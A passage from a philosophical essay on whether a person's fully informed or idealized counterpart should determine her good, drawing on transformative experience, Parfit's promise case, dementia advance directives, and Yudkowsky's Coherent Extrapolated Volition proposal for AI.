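The Bond film and the island both change someone's values without giving him a reason in advance. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks whether people can ever acquire new values through their own efforts. She adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson's work on moral responsibility:

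- If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. Someone who values her health and comes to value exercise as a way of protecting it has found a means, not a new end.
- If the new values don't follow from the old ones, they came by accident or from outside. She has changed, but she hasn't changed herself.

Callard finds the same division in a later article by Noggle, who contrasts changes that follow a self's "own internal logic" with changes that come from sudden injury or "nefarious brain surgery". If these were the only possibilities, every counterpart of Mara would be either a more consistent version of her or the result of something that merely happened to her.

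Callard's third possibility is *aspiration*, the work of coming to appreciate a value that one only partly grasps. Someone who wants to love classical music may arrange to meet a friend at a concert so that she won't go to a film instead, and then pinch herself to stay awake. She can't yet hear most of what there is to enjoy, but she has an inkling of it and knows that her understanding is incomplete. The value she is pursuing doesn't follow from her existing ones, but she isn't pursuing it at random.

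Callard argues that the dilemma seems inescapable because people assume that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. She thinks the reverse is true of the aspirant, who looks up to the person she is trying to become and judges herself by that person's standards. Her present desires and half-formed ideas, not her future appreciation, cause her to go to the concert. But pinching yourself through a symphony is ordinarily a sign that you *don't* appreciate it, so what she is doing makes full sense only in light of the appreciation it is meant to lead to.

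Callard's view also challenges Noggle's rule that idealization should leave the core of a person intact. Both use the image of a ship rebuilt at sea, but Callard points out that the sailors don't have to replace each plank with a similar one. They could gradually turn a rowboat into a trireme without going ashore. A person may likewise change her deepest values by her own efforts, without being forced to.

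However, the later self in Callard's account has authority over someone who is *trying* to become it. Mara isn't trying to become an unbeliever. If she is trying to deepen her faith, a wiser believer sets the relevant standard. If she has long been trying to believe only what survives honest scrutiny, the unbelieving counterpart may be closer to the person she is trying to be. The counterpart's authority depends on what Mara is working towards, which 1,000 years of information doesn't supply.

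Aspiration can also lead people badly astray. A recruit to a cult may have an inkling of something valuable, rely on her mentors and work hard to appreciate teachings that at first seem strange. Callard accepts that aspirants risk disappointment, but a recruit who learns to value the teachings won't be disappointed. Aspiration can explain how the change was her own work, but it doesn't show that she gained an insight.

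### New selves, and many of them

Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it both teaches someone what only that kind of experience can teach and changes her core preferences or how she defines herself. Having a child, emigrating and joining the military can all be transformative. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience can't know what her new life will be like, or what she will be like when she is living it.

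According to Paul, "strictly speaking, you are the same person" after a transformative experience, but the self you are now is not the self you once were. Glazier remarks that it isn't altogether clear what Paul means by a "self" in an earlier statement of her view. If she means a person's character and what they care about most, as the first half of her sentence suggests, then someone can become a new self and remain numerically the same person. Mara, for example, could become a new self by losing her faith without becoming a different person in this sense.

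Transformation can be gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance isn't transformative, and neither is having coffee with them, or dinner after that, so it would be hard to say exactly when the person became a new self.

The same experience can also change people in different ways. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war may leave some people much kinder and others much more callous. This is a problem for theories in which the counterpart has experienced everything relevant. Earlier experiences change the person who has the later ones, so two counterparts could have the same experiences in a different order and end up with different values.

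Carlsmith describes how chance meetings can lead the same person to different views. Suppose you meet Suzy, who admires the Stoics, and follow her to Delaware for her medical training. You soon read Seneca and make libertarian friends. If you had met someone else that year, you might have read different books, made different friends and formed different opinions. More information may not make these two versions of you agree. If facts can't determine which ends you should pursue, as subjectivists in the tradition of Hume believe, then even knowing *all* the facts won't settle which ends to choose.

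One example from recent work is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, close relationships and interesting work, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her fully informed counterparts include a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investment banker who funds green technology, and an eco-terrorist who enjoys planning attacks on power stations, loves her comrades and has an overwhelming sense of purpose. The conservationist and the marine biologist would probably get along, but the terrorist despises the conservationist for doing so little, and the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's violence.

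A single adviser who understood all these lives from the inside might find several of them equally attractive and have no way to choose. Rosati suspects that no such adviser is possible, which would leave Greenie with several advisers who disagree.

Greenie can't use personal identity to choose among her counterparts, because each may be a way she could have turned out, just as Mara could have become a nurse or a doctor. Advising her to listen to "the one who is really you" therefore rules none of them out. A stricter theory, on which such large changes end a person's existence, might rule out all of them, which wouldn't help her choose either.

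Perhaps she should listen to the counterpart most like her. Scientists sometimes choose similarly between equally good theories, preferring the one that requires the least change to what they already believe. But counting the values that survive may favour one counterpart, while weighing them by how strongly she holds them may favour another. It's also unclear why closeness to her present values should be decisive, when we idealize because her present desires may rest on mistakes. Noggle answers this by giving a person's core concerns special importance. But the terrorist may have kept all the concerns in Greenie's core, including her concern for the environment.

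### Will the counterparts converge?

The disagreement would disappear if all the counterparts came to value the same things after enough learning and reflection. Carlsmith mentions this hope and says it would be convenient, but it remains a guess because nobody has evidence about minds that have finished reflecting. We can explain why careful scientists converge by saying that they all study the same world. A subjectivist can't explain agreement about values this way, but could appeal to a shared human nature or to what the counterparts retain from having begun as the same person.

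Convergence might not be reassuring even if it happened. Carlsmith imagines an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. All his counterparts would agree, as the vampires do, and he could still wonder whether something had gone wrong. A subjectivist could reply that nothing had, because whatever all the counterparts value is valuable by definition, but would then be giving up the distinction between insight and manipulation.

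### Following what the counterparts agree on

Partial agreement among a person's possible idealized selves is easier to believe in than full agreement. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would devote themselves to making helium or eating bricks. If none of the plausible ones favours torturing cats, then torturing cats would be a mistake for him, whichever of them he should listen to.

Requiring unanimity lets the theorist keep the clearest corrections. All the counterparts of the man with the petrol would want him to put down the glass. Greenie's counterparts all want her to protect the environment, so a career that wrecked it for no benefit would be a mistake. But they disagree about which career she should choose, and unanimity can't even rule out terrorism, because one of them favours it.

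She might let them vote. Suppose nine of her counterparts rank three lives as follows:

| Number of counterparts | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Terrorist | Biologist | Banker |
| 3 | Banker | Biologist | Terrorist |
| 2 | Biologist | Banker | Terrorist |

If only first choices count, the terrorist wins with four votes, even though five of the nine rank that life last. If we instead eliminate the life with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes, the biologist drops out and the banker beats the terrorist five to four. Under a *Borda count*, which gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, the biologist wins with 11 points to eight for each of the others.

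Three familiar rules therefore recommend three different lives. Greenie needs another standard to choose a rule, and she can't get it by asking her counterparts to vote on that too. As Carlsmith points out, when a group disagrees about voting procedures, it doesn't help to tell them to vote using the best one.

The theorist also has to decide how to count the counterparts' votes. If thousands of slightly different reading orders turn Greenie into a terrorist and only a few turn her into a biologist, it isn't clear whether the terrorists should get thousands of votes or one. Even if he solved these problems, Greenie might not care about the result, because the counterparts on the winning side may have supported it for incompatible reasons, some of which mean nothing to her. A theory that bases her good on her desires is supposed to avoid assigning her a good she doesn't care about.

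### Letting the actual person choose

The remaining reply is that Greenie can decide for herself. In one version, we imagine that she could see all her ideal counterparts and choose one to trust, much as voters choose a representative who will then use her own judgment. Greenie then has reason to do whatever that counterpart would want her to do. She would be choosing between whole outlooks rather than single actions, and she wouldn't have to choose the most familiar one. She might, for example, feel that the terrorist's outlook was what she had been looking for all along.

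The actual person can have the last word even though theorists introduced idealization because her judgment is unreliable. Her options are already free of factual mistakes and inconsistency, so she is deciding between equally well-informed advisers rather than overruling better-informed ones.

I think this answer only partly succeeds. The options may be free of mistakes, but Greenie can still misunderstand them. If Paul is right, she can't know what it is like to live as a terrorist or a banker without having the experiences that would change her. She may choose the terrorist's life because she imagines the comradeship vividly and the killing hardly at all. We could let her experience each life before choosing, but then the chooser would be another idealized Greenie, whose choice might depend on which life she had tried first.

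It is also unclear whether she could make a mistake after choosing. Suppose she chooses the biologist on Monday and starts living like the banker on Tuesday. She seems to have changed her mind for no reason, but she is still following one of her ideal counterparts. A defender can reply that Tuesday's counterparts are idealized versions of a woman who has already committed herself to biology and perhaps given up her flat. Switching is a mistake unless one of them would still recommend banking after taking that into account.

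Carlsmith gives the actual person even more freedom. He thinks she may reject her idealized self even if every procedure leads to it, partly because somebody has to choose eventually. If Greenie acquires full information and asks what she should do, the answer "whatever you would do with full information" doesn't help, because she already has it and still has to decide. Her counterparts must therefore make at least some choices without consulting a better-informed self. But even if such choices are unavoidable, the actual Greenie may not make them as well as her counterparts would.

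Letting the person choose between their counterparts works better for Greenie than for Mara. The banker and the biologist disagree about how to live, and neither has to be wrong about the world. But if one of Mara's counterparts believes in God and another doesn't, one of them is mistaken. Mara can decide how much of her life to give to her church, but choosing which counterpart to trust can't change whether God exists.

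## What do real cases of radical change show about who speaks for whom?

Mara's idealized counterpart will never exist, so the two will never argue over her care. But real people change a great deal, and their families and doctors sometimes have to choose between what they want now and what they used to want. The best-known philosophical example is invented, but everything in it could happen.

### A promise to a young man

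Tobia adapted Parfit's story of the young Russian nobleman for his second experiment. In the original, the young man signs a document that will automatically give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He can revoke the document only with his wife's consent, so he makes her promise to refuse. He tells her that his socialist ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he no longer exists, and that the man asking for her consent is only "his corrupted later self".

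In middle age the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise. Ordinarily that would be enough, because someone who receives a promise can waive it whatever its terms, just as a general who has ordered his troops to attack and to disregard later orders can still order them to retreat. An exception is when something clouds the person's judgement. If you have made a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, she may reasonably refuse when you beg for one. But the older Russian is thinking clearly, and asks only because he is no longer a socialist.

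Parfit thinks the wife could still believe that her husband can't release her from her promise. She made it to the young man she loved, and she may think of him as an earlier self whom her husband has replaced. Her promise would then resemble one made to a dead friend to help his children, which nobody can now waive. As with the people whose bodies last for ever, talk of earlier and later selves is a way of describing one life. The young socialist and the older man are the same person by Parfit's criterion.

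Mara could similarly tell a friend from church that if she ever stops believing, the friend should treat her as somebody else, whose opinion of the clinic job doesn't count. If the Russian's speech gives his wife a reason to ignore her husband, Mara's seems to give her friend a reason to ignore the idealized counterpart.

But the Russian's speech binds his wife, who agreed to it, and not his later self. Parfit notes that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but he doubts that I can commit my own later selves any more than I can commit other people. The promise also concerns what the wife owes the young man, so she could keep it and still think that losing the estates was bad for her husband.

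### Learning and corruption

Speeches of this kind protect an ideal against every change of mind, including a justified one. Suppose the Russian, as much a socialist as ever, discovers that a local official plans to seize the land as soon as the peasants own it, and asks his wife to revoke the document for that reason. Refusing would not help the young man, since he wanted the peasants to have the land and would have asked the same thing if he had known about the official. To see this, she has to imagine the young man knowing one more fact, which already idealizes him slightly.

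The case is harder if he gives up socialism itself after years of honest reading and argument. Parfit says we can usually ignore a desire we lost because we changed our mind about what is worth wanting, but in a minority of cases we regard the change as a corruption. He doesn't assume that people grow wiser, and remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own work in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.

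Parfit also shows why nobody can simply defer to a wiser future self on a question like this. Suppose Mara accepts that more knowledge would make her wiser about her faith, and also that she would end up an unbeliever. She then already thinks that unbelief is better justified than her faith, so she has in effect changed her mind. If she still believes, she must think that something went wrong during the 1,000 years, and the theorist can't change that by calling the result "idealized".

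Mara might still wonder whether it is arrogant to trust the values she happens to have now. Parfit takes this doubt seriously but thinks it has wider implications than people expect. If Mara shouldn't favour values because she holds them *now*, it is hard to see why she should favour them because *she* would hold them later. The doubt supports giving equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as she is. Her counterpart's values would then get the same weight as those of an equally well-informed Hindu or Marxist, despite the counterpart's connection to her. Parfit doesn't say that we must go this far, since it may be absurd to tell someone not to value more what she values more.

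### Margo's directive

Doctors regularly face a version of the wife's problem. An *advance directive* is a set of instructions a patient leaves in case she becomes unable to make medical decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox legal view is that whoever decides for such a patient should follow her directive if there is one. If there isn't, they should use *substituted judgment*, which means working out what she would have wanted in the circumstances if she had been able to decide. If that is impossible, they should go by her *best interests*, usually understood as general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain.

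Substituted judgment closely resembles Railton's question to A+, but the improvement is small. We imagine the patient regaining an ability she had lost while keeping her values, as Noggle's rule requires. People who knew her can often tell whether the answer sounds right.

The orthodox view faces a problem when a patient's new interests conflict with her old wishes. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman with Alzheimer's disease named Margo, who painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in seemingly random order. He called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably cure it.

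Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should respect her directive. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* describes the distinction he relies on. *Experiential interests* are roughly interests in pleasure and avoiding pain, and Margo still has these. Her *critical interests* concern what she thought made her life worthwhile, and she formed them before she became ill. Dworkin believes it would be crueller to override her critical interests than to withhold the antibiotics.

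Dworkin gives the earlier Margo this authority for two reasons. First, he thinks a patient below a certain threshold of capacity can't form important new interests, so her fundamental interests are still the ones she formed earlier. Second, even if she does have new ones, he thinks respect for autonomy takes priority over doing her good, and only the earlier Margo was capable of autonomy, which for him means acting out of "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". A patient falls below the threshold only if she has lost this ability in her life as a whole, so being unable to follow a complicated medical explanation isn't enough.

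Dworkin argues that keeping Margo alive is irrevocable, just as letting her die is, so the finality of death doesn't make treatment the safer choice. If she lives another five years with dementia, nobody can later remove those years from the life she had hoped to have.

### The patient who is there now

Vulliermet and Kenis (2024) report that the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues against Dworkin that directives fail to capture how people's interests change. Margo signed hers when she cared about her intellect and dignity, but now she cares about her painting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a closely related objection. Any decision about Margo's treatment can affect only her present and future, so it isn't obvious why her doctors should give priority to the interests she had when she signed.

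Dworkin can answer that people have interests in how their lives go as a whole, and that a bad ending can matter even to someone who doesn't notice it. This answer is more convincing if Margo's earlier fears were accurate. But she had never had dementia when she signed, and she may have expected misery or humiliation rather than quiet afternoons painting. She was more capable than the later Margo in almost every way, but she didn't know what her life with dementia would be like.

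Vulliermet and Kenis discuss the film *Still Alice*, in which a linguistics professor with early-onset Alzheimer's records a video asking her future self to end her life. The later Alice might recognize the woman on the screen and still have no reason to obey her. Margo's directive is addressed to doctors, so it doesn't depend on persuading the later Margo.

Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's threshold. She points out that autonomy in his sense involves two abilities, holding genuine values and working out how to act on them. Alzheimer's can destroy the second ability before the first. A woman with a failing memory may be too confused to arrange a visit to her daughter but still value her family deeply. If she once prized independence above everything and refused life-prolonging treatment for that reason, Dworkin's view gives the old refusal priority. On Jaworska's view, the woman's present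 love of her family counts, and her carers should work out how to act on it for her.

It is less clear whether Margo values her painting in this sense or only enjoys it, and Jaworska's view doesn't protect someone who has lost the capacity to value anything. APA's *Dementia Decision Making* (2026) argues that existing theories offer limited guidance for people who increasingly depend on others, and proposes making a patient's legacy central.

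Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska could all agree that Margo is numerically the same woman who signed the directive and still disagree about whether she should be given antibiotics.

### If the patient is somebody else

Some philosophers do make identity central. Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, asks what should follow if dementia produces a different individual. Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, explains why this would be serious on a psychological view of identity like Parfit's. If a patient wrote a directive and then lost psychological continuity, her directive would be a decision about someone else, much as if she had refused treatment for her neighbour. If the patient died as a result, the refusal might be closer to killing another person than to suicide.

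Severe dementia could break psychological continuity even though it develops gradually, because someone who keeps very few memories and intentions may fall below Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness even from one day to the next. That would be a reason to deny that the patient is Margo, but it doesn't apply to an idealized counterpart that gains knowledge without losing anything.

Dowie considers two ways to accept Parfit's view and still give directives some force. Allen Buchanan thinks a directive loses authority gradually as psychological continuity weakens, much as a counterpart's authority declines on the degree view. Alasdair Maclean compares a person's relation to her later self with a parent's relation to a child. Dowie objects that both proposals would stop most dying people from refusing treatment, because dying itself destroys psychological continuity, if only for a few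 seconds.

This objection doesn't seem decisive. An unconscious patient about to die has no new wishes or pleasures for a directive to override, while Margo has both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law first developed directives for conditions such as persistent vegetative state, where no such conflict can arise. Buchanan could therefore say that weak continuity reduces a directive's authority only when the later patient has interests of her own.

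Dowie defends advance directives as contracts between patients and doctors. Life insurance and wills also take effect after the person who arranged them has lost all psychological continuity. But two people can't ordinarily make a contract to let a third die, so this defense works only if the patient is still the person who signed. Dowie replies that the patient keeps the same social and legal identity, drawing on Marya Schechtman's view that someone can go on living a person's life within a family and a society after losing the mental abilities of a person. This may be a good reason to treat Margo as the signer of her directive, but it doesn't show whether her old values should override her present ones.

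*Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* (Ott, 2009) examines Jeff McMahan's different argument for Dworkin's conclusion. McMahan imagines a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work and is in the very early stages of Alzheimer's. She thinks that living with dementia would be horribly degrading and worse than ceasing to exist, although her life will be worth living as long as she remains competent. McMahan holds that *prudential unity relations*, the relations that give us reason for self-interested concern about our own futures, bind her earlier life together very strongly but connect it only weakly to the later patient. He would follow her directive out of respect for the earlier life, which was reasonably full and complete.

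Ott objects that weak relations should also count against the directive. If the woman has little self-interested reason to care about the later patient, she also has less standing to decide what happens to that patient. McMahan could answer that he respects the earlier life for its own sake, so the strength of its connection to the later patient doesn't matter. But people respect the dead too, and they don't usually think that a dead woman's wishes justify withholding antibiotics from someone who is content.

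Ott's solution uses Lynne Baker's view that an organism can constitute a person without being identical to her, roughly as a piece of marble constitutes a statue. The organism now in the hospital bed made the directive when it was, in a derivative sense, a person, so no new being has appeared and no person has bound another. This explains how Margo's signature could still be relevant, but Dresser could accept all of it and still ask why the organism shouldn't have its antibiotics.

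### "That's the illness talking"

Relatives may avoid the metaphysics by saying that the illness is not the person. If Margo shouted at her daughter, the daughter might say that it was the disease shouting, and still visit the next day because the patient is her mother. She could do both consistently, because she would only be denying that the shouting expresses what her mother cares about. The same reasoning could support the directive if Margo's present contentment is also just a product of the disease, though Margo still feels that contentment, whatever caused it.

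The *earlier* wish can also be the one that seems to come from an illness. Dowie describes the case of Kerrie Wooltorton, who had a long history of depression. In 2007 she poisoned herself and called an ambulance because she didn't want to die alone or in pain. She refused life-saving treatment, both aloud and in a written advance decision she had brought for when she lost consciousness. Her doctors judged that she had the mental capacity to refuse, so they did not treat her, and she died.

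Wooltorton's values didn't change between her refusal and her death, so her doctors had to decide whether she could speak for herself at all, not which of two selves to listen to. A relative could have accepted that she was the same woman throughout and still have said that her refusal came from depression, because having the same values from one hour to the next doesn't show that someone's judgement is free from illness.

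The distinction becomes harder to draw when someone identifies with her illness. Sharon, the painter in Hawkins's example, is somewhat proud of her depression because she sees it as a mark of her gift. Her friends may say the medicine would free the real Sharon, but she would say it would replace her. Idealization raises the same problem. Mara's friends at church may attribute the counterpart's advice to 1,000 years of isolation rather than to Mara, and the theorist can't answer them just by pointing out that isolation isn't a disease.

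### Reasons from a future self

On what Hawkins calls the *future-based reasons view*, a person has most self-interested reason to choose whichever possible future contains the greatest balance of good over bad for her. What is good for her at a future time depends on what she and the world will be like *then*. So for Hawkins, the decision about Sharon's medicine doesn't depend on what she wants now or on who she really is. Sharon already has reason to take it, even though she doesn't now want the life it would give her.

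Hawkins says that the reason doesn't come from what a fully informed Sharon would want for her. The view is therefore a rival to full information accounts. An informed Sharon might correctly predict that she would enjoy her new work, but her wishes wouldn't make the work good for her.

Sharon may protest that giving up art would be a mistake. Hawkins thinks people find it natural to say this because part of valuing something is believing that you are right to value it. But art can be immensely valuable even if keeping it in her life isn't good for Sharon. She could still think that paintings matter and recognize that she would be better off leaving other people to make them.

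Hawkins disagrees with McMahan about whether weak connections reduce such reasons. In McMahan's example "The Cure", a patient must choose between certain death and a treatment that would alter her mind as radically as the scientist's procedure would alter Chloe's. McMahan thinks many people would care less about a future self so unlike them, and he uses this to support a theory on which a person's interest in her future depends partly on how closely she is related to it. Hawkins doubts that these feelings matter so much. She thinks the patient should take the cure, because the only alternative is death and her life afterwards would be well worth living.

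The future-based view need not conflict with what Parfit says about ideals, because Hawkins is writing only about self-interested reasons. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security and status in 20 years. Parfit argues that it would be irrational for the young man to give equal weight to ideals he now finds contemptible. The young Russian can likewise refuse to give any weight to his older self's conservatism, and still admit that giving away the land would be bad for the older man if it left him cold and hungry.

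### From Margo to Mara

The cases differ from idealization in ways that affect which arguments we can reuse.

| | The Russian | Margo | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes claim authority | The young man's | The earlier Margo's | The counterpart's |
| That self's capacities, compared with the other's | About the same | Much greater | Far greater |
| Do both selves ever exist? | Yes, at different times | Yes, at different times | No |
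| Who lives with the decision? | The older man | The later Margo | Mara |

Margo's capacities have fallen, while Mara's rise as she becomes the counterpart, but in both cases the more capable self's wishes are supposed to have authority. Dworkin gives the earlier Margo authority over the later one only because the later one has lost her autonomy altogether, so on his view greater capacity alone would not give the counterpart authority over Mara. Mara is far above his threshold, and further still above Jaworska's. She resembles a competent patient, who may refuse an operation even if every cleverer person would accept it. Dowie quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who ruled in 1914 that every adult "of sound mind" has a right to determine what happens to her own body.

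A full information theorist can consistently accept this right, because it concerns who may decide, while his theory concerns what is good for the person deciding. A patient may have the right to refuse a safe and simple operation and still be making a terrible mistake about her own good by refusing it. Similarly, Mara's right to choose her job does not settle whether the counterpart's wishes determine which job is better for her.

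Reasons for loyalty to a former self don't apply to an idealized counterpart. The young Russian asked his wife for a promise, and she gave it. Margo lived by her values for decades and signed a document to protect them. A relative or doctor who ignores these commitments may wrong the person who made them. Mara's counterpart has made no commitments and loved nobody, so she can't betray it by ignoring its advice. If loyalty matters here, it is a reason to side with Mara, who has spent years living by her faith.

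Dresser's concern for the patient in the bed does apply to Mara, because she is the one who will work at the clinic or stay at the hospital. On Hawkins's view, how she will fare there also matters. The counterpart is better placed to judge this than the earlier Margo, who had to guess what dementia would be like, because it knows how Mara would feel on an ordinary day in either job. To answer Railton's question, it must also imagine being in her place. It is less certain that it could still do that after 1,000 years without living an ordinary day itself.

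## What changes when a machine works out the counterpart's wishes?

A philosopher can define someone's good by her counterpart's wishes without knowing what those wishes are, but a machine built to act on them needs a way to work them out. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. The Fred who knows is so close to the actual Fred that we say "Fred wants box B" without mentioning a counterpart.

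Yudkowsky then asks what Fred's volition would be about how to program an advanced AI. In this example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of such a thing. He would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize the man he would become, and expects that different possible Freds would write different programs. But some of Fred's present wishes already apply. He wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

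Under the proposal, a machine would estimate, or *extrapolate*, the volition of everyone alive and act where those volitions agree, or *cohere*.

### What each clause changes

The machine has to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

*Knowing more* changes someone's beliefs. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect he would want it if he knew there was no orange juice. For Mara, the clause covers both the clinic's accounts and the forged letter that her church values. Noggle's rule seems to exempt facts that might disturb a person's core, but Yudkowsky doesn't exempt them.

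*Thinking faster* changes what Mara can do with her beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra thought changes his method but not his goal, though Yudkowsky also counts thinking smarter, with more neurons, as thinking faster. Mara's 1,000 years of reflection in one night are faster thinking too, and they lead her to lose her faith.

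*Being more the people we wished we were* changes a person's character. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and believes his reason is that Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The machine predicts that this hope would grow stronger as he matured, and that with less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

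This privileges Fred's wish about his own hatred in a way that Carlsmith questioned in Harriet's case. But Yudkowsky also relies on predicting that the wish would last and deepen. The crueller Harriet, whose wish to be kind lasts for an hour a year after a sentimental film, might not meet that condition. Arbital's version replaces this clause with better self-knowledge and self-control, and acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should govern the others.

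*Having grown up farther together* changes a person's history and her company. Yudkowsky doesn't want the machine to work out who you would become "alone in a padded cell". If Mara's friends at church blamed her counterpart's unbelief on 1,000 years of isolation, this would answer them. But everyone else in her imagined life is changing too. Her congregation might lose its faith along with her, or it might argue her back into hers. So what Mara would want depends partly on who her priest and sister would have become.

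Yudkowsky adds that a volition should include only the desires its owner would want included. Mara would presumably include her faith but exclude the wish to quit nursing that she has at four in the morning. A better-informed Mara might exclude her faith too, so the result depends heavily on which Mara's preferences the machine uses.

### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky proposes a measure of how far an extrapolation has gone. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self, together with how firm the steps were that led to it. He describes several levels:

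- At *ground zero* is the person's actual decision.
- At *short distance* is a volition she would readily agree with if someone explained it.
- At *medium distance* is one that she would accept only after long education and argument, though it would then seem obvious in retrospect.
- At *long distance* is one that her present self finds incomprehensible, as opposed to merely outrageous or annoying.

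Distance is a property of a wish, not of the mind that has it. Suppose a counterpart with a brain the size of a galaxy wants Mara to turn down the clinic job because the clinic will close within a year. That wish is at short distance, even if almost nothing in the counterpart's mind came from her. A woman who differs from Mara only in no longer seeing the point of prayer might want something Mara can't make sense of, and that wish would be at long distance. So distance doesn't measure identity or psychological connectedness. It addresses the worry that the counterpart no longer speaks for us, because it depends on whether we could come to agree with the counterpart. Shemmer's requirement is similar, although he allows someone the person trusts to understand the wish on her behalf.

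The further the counterpart is from the actual person, the less the machine should act on the counterpart's wishes, and instructions should lose force faster than warnings. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our very distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't comprehend. That probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

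The difference between warnings and instructions helps Mara less. Yudkowsky reasons that ruling out one narrow range of futures takes less influence than steering people into one. If Mara had 50 jobs to choose from, a warning against the clinic would leave her 49. She has only two, so warning her against one amounts to telling her to take the other.

Medium distance also poses a problem, because the novel that turns altruists into egoists fits the description well. Its readers need a long education before egoism seems obvious to them. To exclude the novel, Yudkowsky would have to rely on the firmness of the steps, so he would need a way to tell firm steps from persuasive ones. He calls his measures ad hoc and expects to replace them. He also reports that two days after writing the essay, he doubted whether his rules about influence belonged in the machine's starting procedure.

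*Spread* describes how unpredictable a volition is. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee. If Mara would lose her faith if she read the history first but keep it if she read the theology first, her volition about religion has a wide spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana once he had it but would complain if he didn't get one. Mara would be muddled if she would resent the church after taking the job but miss it if she turned the job down.

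When a person's counterparts disagree, the machine can use this spread to decide how to act. Where the course of events depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, it should leave the options open and wait. If the spread and muddle are too great, it should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. By contrast, crazy88 and co-author explain that theories that define value by an ideal adviser have to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. They regard extrapolating one person's volition as only a technique for finding out, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to her.

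On that reading, the machine's estimate is evidence, which can come from a stranger, as a pharmacist's advice does. But we still need to know what it is evidence of. Arbital pairs the proposal with a theory on which the question "What is right?" is about what an idealized version of oneself would want. For anyone who accepts that theory, the counterpart's wishes again determine what is right, so the earlier objections still apply.

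Yudkowsky says the result would have no moral authority and he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Between friends, he thinks nobody should extrapolate beyond what the other person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". The machine, though, would act as well as advise. If people's future selves would predictably be horrified by a decision, it might overrule that decision now. Yudkowsky would prefer it to set a few background rules rather than manage individual lives, so it might well leave the clinic alone. Even so, the machine could change the world on behalf of people Mara might have become, while she kept all her current opinions.

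### Whose volition, and whose goal?

To extrapolate everyone's volition, a machine has to tell who counts as someone. *On What Selves Are*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that "self" is a *mongrel concept*, one word for several different notions. Each of these is a *cluster concept*, which has typical features but few necessary ones. Something that falls under a cluster concept can change dramatically and remain the same thing if it changes gradually, so a self can remain the same self while its goals shift a great deal over ten years. Like Parfit's overlapping chains, this view allows Mara's slowly changing counterpart to be the same self as Mara, but it doesn't give Mara a reason to obey her.

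The essay suggests that a machine with human-like intelligence could identify selves with a Turing test, by checking whether a candidate can converse like a human. Such a test might show that the counterpart is a self, but not that it is Mara's. It also seems to misclassify some candidates. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, note that machines can now converse in natural language, which babies and many people with advanced dementia can't do.

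Babies and people with dementia trouble Yudkowsky for another reason. If a machine extrapolated a baby's volition from the baby's mind alone, the result might not want to become an adult, because that aim comes from the baby's genes and parents and isn't yet in its psychology. Extrapolating Margo's volition might similarly produce a mind with no wish for what the rest of us would call a rescue. This is one reason he would start from the combined volition of humanity and let that determine how to treat such cases.

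Leibo and colleagues object to treating that combined volition as the goal. In their view, the proposal suggests that all moral disagreements result from misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They follow Michael Walzer, who thinks each culture has its own "thick" morality, full of particular detail. People don't experience their morality as a shared core with local additions. Mara may feel her duty to pray before a shift as strongly as her duty not to lie to patients, although far more people would recognize the second. Leibo and colleagues would rather study the laws, norms and institutions that let people live together without sharing a goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also avoids assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

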